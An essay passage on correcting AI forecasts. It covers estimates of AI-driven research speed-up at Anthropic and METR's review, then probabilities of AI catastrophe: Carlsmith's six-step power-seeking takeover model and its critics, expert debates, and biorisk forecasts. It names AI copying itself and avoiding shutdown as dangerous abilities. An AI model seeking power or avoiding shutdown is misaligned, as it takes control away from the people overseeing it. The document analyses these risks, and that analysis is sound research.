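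He set current uplift at 2x. He treated METR's 1.04x as roughly a lower bound and also considered the staff's 4x and Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7x for AI research labour as a whole. He required 20x for the Automated Coder. The group's full model gives 32x, but it leaves out the possibility that AIs do the same coding less efficiently than people.

The table shows how many months pass before uplift reaches 20x.

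| Current uplift | Doubling every 2 months | Every 3.5 months | Every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 18 | 31 | 44 |
| 1.2x | 13 | 23 | 33 |
| 2x | 8 | 15 | 21 |
| 4x | 5 | 9 | 13 |

Kokotajlo's values give 21 months, or about May 2028. Starting from 1.2x instead gives 33 months. Exaggeration therefore still affects the date through the starting point, even though it cancels out of the growth rate. If staff overstate the speedup's excess over 1x by a factor of k, correcting for this moves the date later by T × log₂ k, where T is the time the excess takes to double. Correcting a reported 4x to 2x reduces the excess from 3 to 1, so k is 3. This adds eight months if the excess doubles every five months, but only three if it doubles every two.

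Forecasters can correct the starting point more easily than the doubling time, because one good experiment could measure current uplift, while a growth rate needs at least two comparable measurements. AI companies keep changing both the models and the survey questions, which makes measurements hard to compare. METR's survey of technical workers used the same wording for each year. Its results imply that the excess in value doubled in about seven months, although respondents gave the earlier figure from memory a year later. This supports a slower rate than the Anthropic surveys do, but for workers who mostly lacked access to Anthropic's internal models.

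### Records of output

A company's records can provide a check on what its staff report. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. The company also produced more code per person, closed more sales per representative and processed more contracts. These comparisons do not require anyone to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. But employees may take up a new tool just as they start a project that suits it, which would exaggerate the tool's effect.

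Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate AI uplift from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He concluded that if a line of code is as useful and concise as it used to be, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree.

The estimated uplift depends heavily on how much of the code is useful. Suppose research output is proportional to the square root of useful code when everything else stays the same. Eight times as much code then gives an uplift of 2.8x if all of it is useful, 2x if half of the lines are padding that a person would not have written, and 1.4x if three-quarters are. Counting code avoids errors of memory, but it requires a judgment about how much of the code was worth writing.

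### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November assessment estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving, which is a better guide to AI timelines than how fast Anthropic's staff feel they are working. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment and put the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees on the work for 11 weeks. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

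The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This interval understates the uncertainty, because other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. An unusually slow period before October 2025 could also make the acceleration look larger than it is.

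METR gave self-reports very little weight. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that staff used emoji to vote in informal Slack polls on how much the best internal model sped up their own work. The average answer in October was about twelvefold, which METR considered very loose evidence.

The 12x figure and METR's factor of two measure different things, so the gap between them is not evidence that staff exaggerate sixfold. An engineer who prepares experiments 12 times faster still has to wait for them to run, and many will fail.

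Cotra estimated how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of progress. Some progress comes from using more computing power for training, so algorithms would have to improve more than twice as fast, and she put the figure at two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the speedup in algorithms, or four to nine times. She raised this to about 10x because faster researchers also use up the easy ideas faster. Her result is close to the 12x in the polls.

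The match is less impressive when the same steps are applied to METR's full range of uncertainty. The table assumes that algorithms normally account for half of progress, and it leaves out the final allowance for harder ideas. Its rows cover the range of AI-driven speed-ups implied by METR's estimates, and the middle row uses the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues calculated.

| Overall speed-up from AI | Speed-up in algorithms | Labour uplift needed |
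|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 1.4x | 2.0x |
| 1.7x | 2.4x | 5.8x |
| 2.4x | 3.8x | 14x |

The needed uplift varies sevenfold, so the assessment can't show whether the staff's 12x is accurate, but it does cast doubt on Kokotajlo's correction. On his assumptions, coding uplift would have risen from 2x in August to about 2.3x in October. That fits only the bottom of the range, even though AI probably speeds up coding more than the rest of research. If the true figure in October was 5.8x, the wait for 20x is about nine months shorter than he assumed.

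His doubling time also looks too long. AI Futures Project had treated Mythos Preview as ahead of a steady trend, but the unreleased models that METR examined make a lasting change in the trend more likely than a single jump. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, a doubling time of 3.5 months on the old trend becomes 1.8 months, close to the two months in the raw surveys. The October polls suggest slower growth. If the speedup rose from 4x in April to 12x in October, its excess over 1x doubled every 3.2 months, though an emoji vote and a staff survey are hardly comparable.

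Deferring to Greenblatt probably made the error larger. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Kokotajlo had good reason to distrust the surveys, but he had no measurement showing that uplift was growing as slowly as he assumed.

### What Anthropic removed

Readers can't check the strongest evidence for this conclusion, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. Among other things, it removed important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose where they depended on redacted material.

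METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain how to combine it, so it doesn't necessarily point to an even larger speed-up. The estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration depends especially heavily on METR's judgment. A reader who trusts METR less should widen her range but keep it centred on a factor of two, because the redactions give her no reason to move it up or down.

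Anthropic's public estimate in August seems to have been too low, if anything. According to Brinsa, the company wrote in its public risk report that AI had sped up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version gave a central estimate slightly under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it called a total above two plausible. METR used one of the leading indicators in that version to calculate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anyone who had lowered the August estimate because Anthropic profits from excitement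 about AI would have moved further from METR's estimate.

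## Correcting risk estimates that cannot yet be scored

METR could compare what Anthropic's staff believed about their speed with benchmark scores and company data. Nobody can check a probability of AI catastrophe this way, because no such catastrophe has happened and most forecast deadlines are decades away. Anyone correcting such a probability has to argue that people's reasoning about the subject makes their estimates too low or too high.

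### Joe Carlsmith's six steps

One of the most closely reviewed estimates comes from Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke one story of catastrophe into six steps, all of which have to happen by 2070. He gave each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

- 65% that developers can build AI systems that make plans, understand how to gain power, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion.
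- 80% that there are strong incentives to build them.
- 40% that it is much harder to build such systems that don't seek power than ones that do but still look attractive to use.
- 65% that some of them seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
- 40% that this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
- 95% that this is an existential catastrophe, which drastically reduces the value of humanity's future.

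Multiplying the six gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051,

or about 5%. Carlsmith said he would probably add a point or two for catastrophes that skip one of the steps. The figure was unstable. When he put low and high values into the steps, the answer ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that it had risen above 10%.

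People often judge a detailed story more likely because they can picture it, although an added detail can never make a story more likely. Splitting the story into steps guards against this mistake, because a reader who easily imagines an AI takeover has to stop at each step and ask what might prevent it. At the fourth step, for example, Carlsmith expected smaller failures to come first and give people time to respond.

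He had also tried to correct for the fact that most of the people he discussed AI risk with were already worried about it. He allowed for this "hazily" in his numbers and did not say how much he had adjusted them, so a reader who discounts his estimate for the same reason may be correcting it a second time.

### The dispute over multiplying steps

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, thinks that multiplying the probabilities of a series of stages usually gives an answer that is too low. His main example in *The multiple stage fallacy* comes from Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. After Trump had passed four, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put his chance at 74%.

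Yudkowsky's main objection is that people don't change their minds enough when they imagine the earlier steps happening. Suppose six steps all depend on how careful companies and governments are. Each step has an 80% chance if they are careless and a 20% chance if they are careful. The two cases are equally likely, so each step considered alone has a 50% chance. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.6%, but the right answer is the average of 0.8⁶ and 0.2⁶, which is 13%. A forecaster who took the earlier steps fully into account would get this answer by multiplying 50%, 68%, 76%, 79%, 80% and 80%, which rise because each step that happens is further evidence of carelessness.

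Yudkowsky adds that people tend to avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, so a longer list of steps gives a lower overall probability. They may also overlook other routes to the same outcome.

Yudkowsky's Silver example supports a smaller correction than it might seem to. If Silver had given the last two stages a combined 74% and kept 50% for each of the first four, his estimate would have been 4.6% instead of 1.6%, and Trump's nomination would still have been a big surprise. Yudkowsky's other example, the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that people frozen after death can one day be revived, has no outcome yet. Kaufman replied that he had taken the earlier steps into account and wanted to see more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, he also defends working through the steps as protection against the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect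 projects to go too smoothly.

The argument implies the direction of the correction but not its size. If the odds at every step of Carlsmith's estimate should be 1.5 times as high, the total rises from 5.1% to 11.2%. The same correction raises his published three-step version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, from 4.6% to 9.0%. If he had given 5.1% as a single estimate without steps, it would rise to 7.5%. A larger correction for a longer chain fits Yudkowsky's theory, but nobody has measured how large the bias is at each step.

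Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, reviewed Carlsmith's report and thought its 5% estimate was far too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he warns that someone trying to look reasonably uncertain will put each step near 50%, which gives 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. His own quick estimates were 77% with Carlsmith's three steps and 69% with six, and he took the gap as a sign that splitting the risk into more steps had lowered his answer too.

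Carlsmith's two versions both gave about 5%, which counts slightly against this explanation. But he had deliberately made them consistent, and he admitted that he was used to thinking in six steps.

Soares also showed that a chain of steps can make survival look unlikely. If humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community, and the chances of these are 50%, 75% and 60%, then its chance of survival is only 22.5%. Carlsmith replied that people might survive without all three. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that long lists of possible routes to catastrophe can also mislead. Six independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 47% chance of at least one, so a writer who slightly overestimates each route's chance ends up with a large total.

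Carlsmith's general answer was that some stories do need many things to happen, and multiplying the probabilities is then reasonable, as with winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning during a shark attack. If the steps share a cause, he would make that cause a separate step. He also doubted that the routes he had left out made up more than half of the total risk. Even if they made up half, including them would only double his estimate. He conceded that the fourth and fifth steps might be more closely linked than he had assumed, and he was considering a higher figure for the fifth. Raising it from 40% to 60% would have brought the total to 7.7%.

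### How far the reviewers disagreed

Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021) collects the other responses, including those of the philosophers Christian Tarsney and David Thorstad. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked 21 superforecasters to go through the same six steps. The table shows their median for each step.

| Step | Carlsmith | Carlsmith, odds raised by half | Soares | Tarsney | Superforecasters | Thorstad |
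|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can build it | 65% | 74% | 85% | 55% | 80% | 75% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 86% | 100% | 80% | 90% | 20% |
| Hard to make safe | 40% | 50% | 90% | 50% | 58% | 0.1% |
| $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 74% | 95% | 40% | 25% | 30% |
| Humanity loses power | 40% | 50% | 95% | 50% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 97% | 100% | 80% | 40% | 98% |
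| All six | 5.1% | 11.2% | 69% | 3.5% | 1% | 0.00002% |

Thorstad's estimate is about one in five million. It is that low mainly because he gave two of the steps less than a 1% chance, and raising all his odds by half would only raise it to about one in a million. Soares's and Thorstad's estimates differ by a factor of about three million, whereas this correction roughly doubles Carlsmith's estimate, so the dispute over multiplying steps explains very little of the disagreement.

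The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three steps and much more optimistic about the rest. Their median estimates for the steps multiply to 0.2%, below their overall median of 1%. Medians of separate answers don't have to multiply to the overall median, so this gap does not prove that splitting the question into steps lowered their estimates.

Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, corrects in the other direction. He gives each step a range of possible probabilities and gets a best estimate of about 1.6%, stressing that the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. But someone making a decision needs the average over the possibilities. If there is a 60% chance that the risk is 1% and a 40% chance that it is 20%, her probability of catastrophe is 8.6%, even though the risk is probably only 1%.

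### Expecting to become more worried

*Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) later proposed a correction that doesn't depend on how a forecaster divides the story into steps. It describes people who became much more worried after they tried a new model such as GPT-4. That makes sense if they had not expected AI to improve so soon, but if they had, their earlier estimates should already have accounted for the improvement.

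A consistent forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities she may hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. If she has an even chance of ending at 30% or at 2%, she should say

0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 2% = 16%.

If she says 5% instead, she is implying only an 11% chance that her estimate will rise to 30%. She should either raise her estimate now or admit that she doesn't expect to become that worried.

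She can still know which way her estimate will probably move. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the next model impresses her and she moves to 50%, and a 20% chance that it disappoints her and she moves to 10%. Her estimate today should be 42%. Four times out of five it will rise by 8 points, and otherwise it will fall by 32.

The same rule limits how likely she can think a large rise in her estimate is. She should never think it more than 50% likely that her probability will double, or more than 10% likely that it will increase tenfold. Someone at 0.12% should therefore see at most a 1.2% chance of their estimate ever reaching 10%. Carlsmith's own estimate more than doubled in about a year, but at 5% he could consistently have thought such a rise just under 50% likely, so the change alone doesn't show that he had been careless.

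He suspects the usual cause is a failure of imagination. He first heard about AI risk in 2013 and came to take the argument seriously, but it did not feel real to him. He compares this to soldiers who know before they leave that the trenches will be terrible, and are still shocked when they get there.

A forecaster whose risk estimates have kept rising can measure each increase, but the increases reveal a bias only if her later estimates are better than her earlier ones. The case for raising her estimate now is strongest if she became more worried after several releases that were about as capable as she had predicted. If the models were much more capable than she had predicted, she was right to change her mind, and the error to correct is in her capability forecasts. If she raised her estimate once because she found a mistake in her reasoning, she has no reason to expect another increase.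 If she raised it because her friends raised theirs, her later estimates may be no better informed.

Even a real pattern of upward revisions usually justifies less than a full extra step. Suppose a forecaster's estimate has gone from 2% to 5% to 10%. She thinks there is an even chance that the pattern continues and takes her to 20%, and an even chance that new evidence brings her back to 5%. She should move to 12.5% today, the average of the two.

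Some estimates also drift when nothing is wrong with them. If a forecaster gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century and thinks it would bring a 5% chance of catastrophe, her overall estimate is 4%. If AGI arrives, her estimate will probably rise to 5%, because she no longer has to allow for the chance that it won't. Someone who thinks there is a 1% risk every year until 2050 and none afterwards will lower her estimate after each safe year. Repeated swings are more suspicious. According to a calculation in a comment on Carlsmith's essay, a consistent forecaster has less than a half-percent chance of going from 20% to 30% and back ten times.

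Uneventful years are a weak reason to lower a risk estimate. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with weapons sent to Ukraine. Suppose two theories are equally likely, one in which each new type of weapon has a 2% chance of provoking a nuclear strike and one in which it has no chance. After three types are sent without a strike, the first theory still has a 48.5% chance of being true. If the same numbers applied to AI, ten new models without a disaster would lower the dangerous theory's probability only from 50% to about 45%.

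### Eight weeks of argument

If one side of the debate had a simple bias, long discussion with the other side might expose it. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with 22 people in April and May 2023, and Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven participants were specialists worried about AI, whom Open Philanthropy's staff and the effective altruism community had recommended. The other eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two of them specialists.

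For eight weeks, the participants read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Group | Median chance of AI catastrophe by 2100, at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The question covered extinction and a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. The two groups' final estimates differed by a factor of 167. Some participants also changed their estimates for reasons that had little to do with the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4.

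Misunderstanding does not explain the result well, because each group could summarise the other's arguments. Different expectations of AI progress over the century do not explain it well either, because both groups gave a chance of about 90% that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work. They disagreed about how soon AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly.

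The participants looked for questions whose answers would bring their views closer together by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow a typical gap of 22.7 points to 21.5, or by about 5%. They think that probably no single question would greatly narrow such a large disagreement, though better questions than theirs may exist.

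The two sides' estimates moved little in eight weeks, which suggests that a reader can't fix them by pointing out a mistake one side has overlooked, though it doesn't show that either side is unbiased. Their forecasting records won't settle the disagreement either, since the 2022 tournament showed no clear link between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk. Averaging the estimates gives an answer that depends on the method. The arithmetic mean of 20% and 0.12% is 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7%. Extremizing could then push the result up or down, depending on the reference point.

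### Capability errors and the risk of an epidemic

Forecasters have discovered errors about what AI can do more easily than errors about how dangerous it is. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about epidemics in 2025. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. The experts thought AI was years away from matching the virologists on this test, but it already had.

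An expert who held both median views would have given those abilities at most a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%, her overall estimate. If she then learned that AI had all of them, she should move to 1.5%, five times her earlier estimate. She needs no theory about her own bias to do this, since she has already said what she would believe. But she gave the 1.5% on the assumption that AI had several abilities, so news about one of them justifies only part of the increase. Her mistake about the date also gives her no reason to go above 1.5%, because she already assumed the abilities when she gave that figure.

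*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, a follow-up study by Parry, Williams and colleagues, found an error in the opposite direction. The nonprofit Active Site ran a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use language models, including some without their usual biological safeguards. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict how many novices would complete all three tasks.

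| Group of novices | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Internet and language models | 27% | 5.2% |

The percentages correspond to about five people in the first group and four in the second, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit. Still, if the true success rate were 27%, only four successes among about 77 people would be very unlikely. The virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40% for the group with language models, while the superforecasters predicted 16%.

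Anyone who learned from the first study that experts underestimate AI and raised these forecasts to compensate would have made them worse. The two studies measured different things. AI answered written questions about laboratory problems as well as virologists did, but in mid-2025 it did not measurably help beginners do the work by hand. Before using an error about AI's capabilities to adjust a risk estimate, a forecaster needs to know which of these abilities the risk depends on.

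To correct a risk estimate, a forecaster needs to know how strongly the risk depends on AI's usefulness. After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, although the success rate with AI was a fifth of what they had predicted. Parry and colleagues then asked about a later trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without. This fivefold benefit raised the median risk estimate only from 0.3% to 0.7%. With a 50% success rate, it was 1.3%. So these forecasters did not think that a fivefold error about AI's usefulness meant a fivefold error about risk. They may be wrong about that relationship, and neither study tests it.

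### Whether governments should use the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that officials should not use probabilities of human extinction from AI at all. They say a risk estimate needs either similar past events or a well-supported theory. Insurers, for example, have records of car accidents, and astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones and use physics to estimate the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor say that people forecasting extinction from AI have neither, and they call these forecasters' probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers".

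In their view, a good record on other questions does not help much. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never forecasts below 1%, so she greatly overestimates the rarest events. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, noticing the difference between the forecasters would take about a hundred million questions with the log score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

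Those numbers depend on the choice of questions, because only one in a hundred of these events has a probability below 1%. A test of rare events would be much faster. If a forecaster gives 300 independent events a 1% chance each, and those figures are right, there is only a 5% chance that none of the events happens. If none did happen, that would be good evidence that her figures were too high. But such a test would have to use smaller disasters, and Narayanan and Kapoor would doubt that skill at forecasting those carries over to forecasting extinction.

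They suspect that the published estimates are too high. One reason is that enthusiasts are drawn to AI research, and they suspect that people who worry about extinction are also more likely to take up forecasting. Another is that under the log score, the penalty for giving 0% to something that happens is unlimited. They leave aside reasons why the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That rule can't show which way the estimates are biased, though it may be a fair one for making laws.

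Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help over a range of risk levels, including a negligible one. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that good policies should also work if the risk is high. In another reply, *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at Metaculus argues that probabilities let people see who has forecast AI progress well, and that they complement scenario planning.

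Officials can be cautious without changing the probability. Suppose a measure costs C and removes a share r of the risk of a loss L. It is worth taking if the probability of the loss is greater than

C / (r × L).

If a policy removes a tenth of the risk and costs 1/20,000 of the loss it guards against, it is worth adopting when the risk is above 0.05%. Both groups in the 2023 debate should support it, since even the sceptics put the risk at 0.12%. If the policy costs 1/100 of the loss, the threshold rises to 10%, and only the concerned group should support it. Several sceptics called their own estimates worryingly high, and one saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity dies.

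If an official raises a 5% estimate to 10% to be safe, a colleague may add a second margin of safety, a mistake that Tetlock and Mellers warned of in intelligence work. Readers already interpret these numbers very differently. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%.

Another of the essay's readers pointed out that estimates of AI risk already include guesses about how people will respond to it, a problem that no correction to the number solves. Carlsmith assumed in his 5% estimate that companies and governments will prevent some disasters after seeing smaller ones, and some of the concerned participants in 2023 lowered their estimates because politicians had begun to pay attention. If officials do less because an estimate is low, the risk may turn out higher than the estimate.
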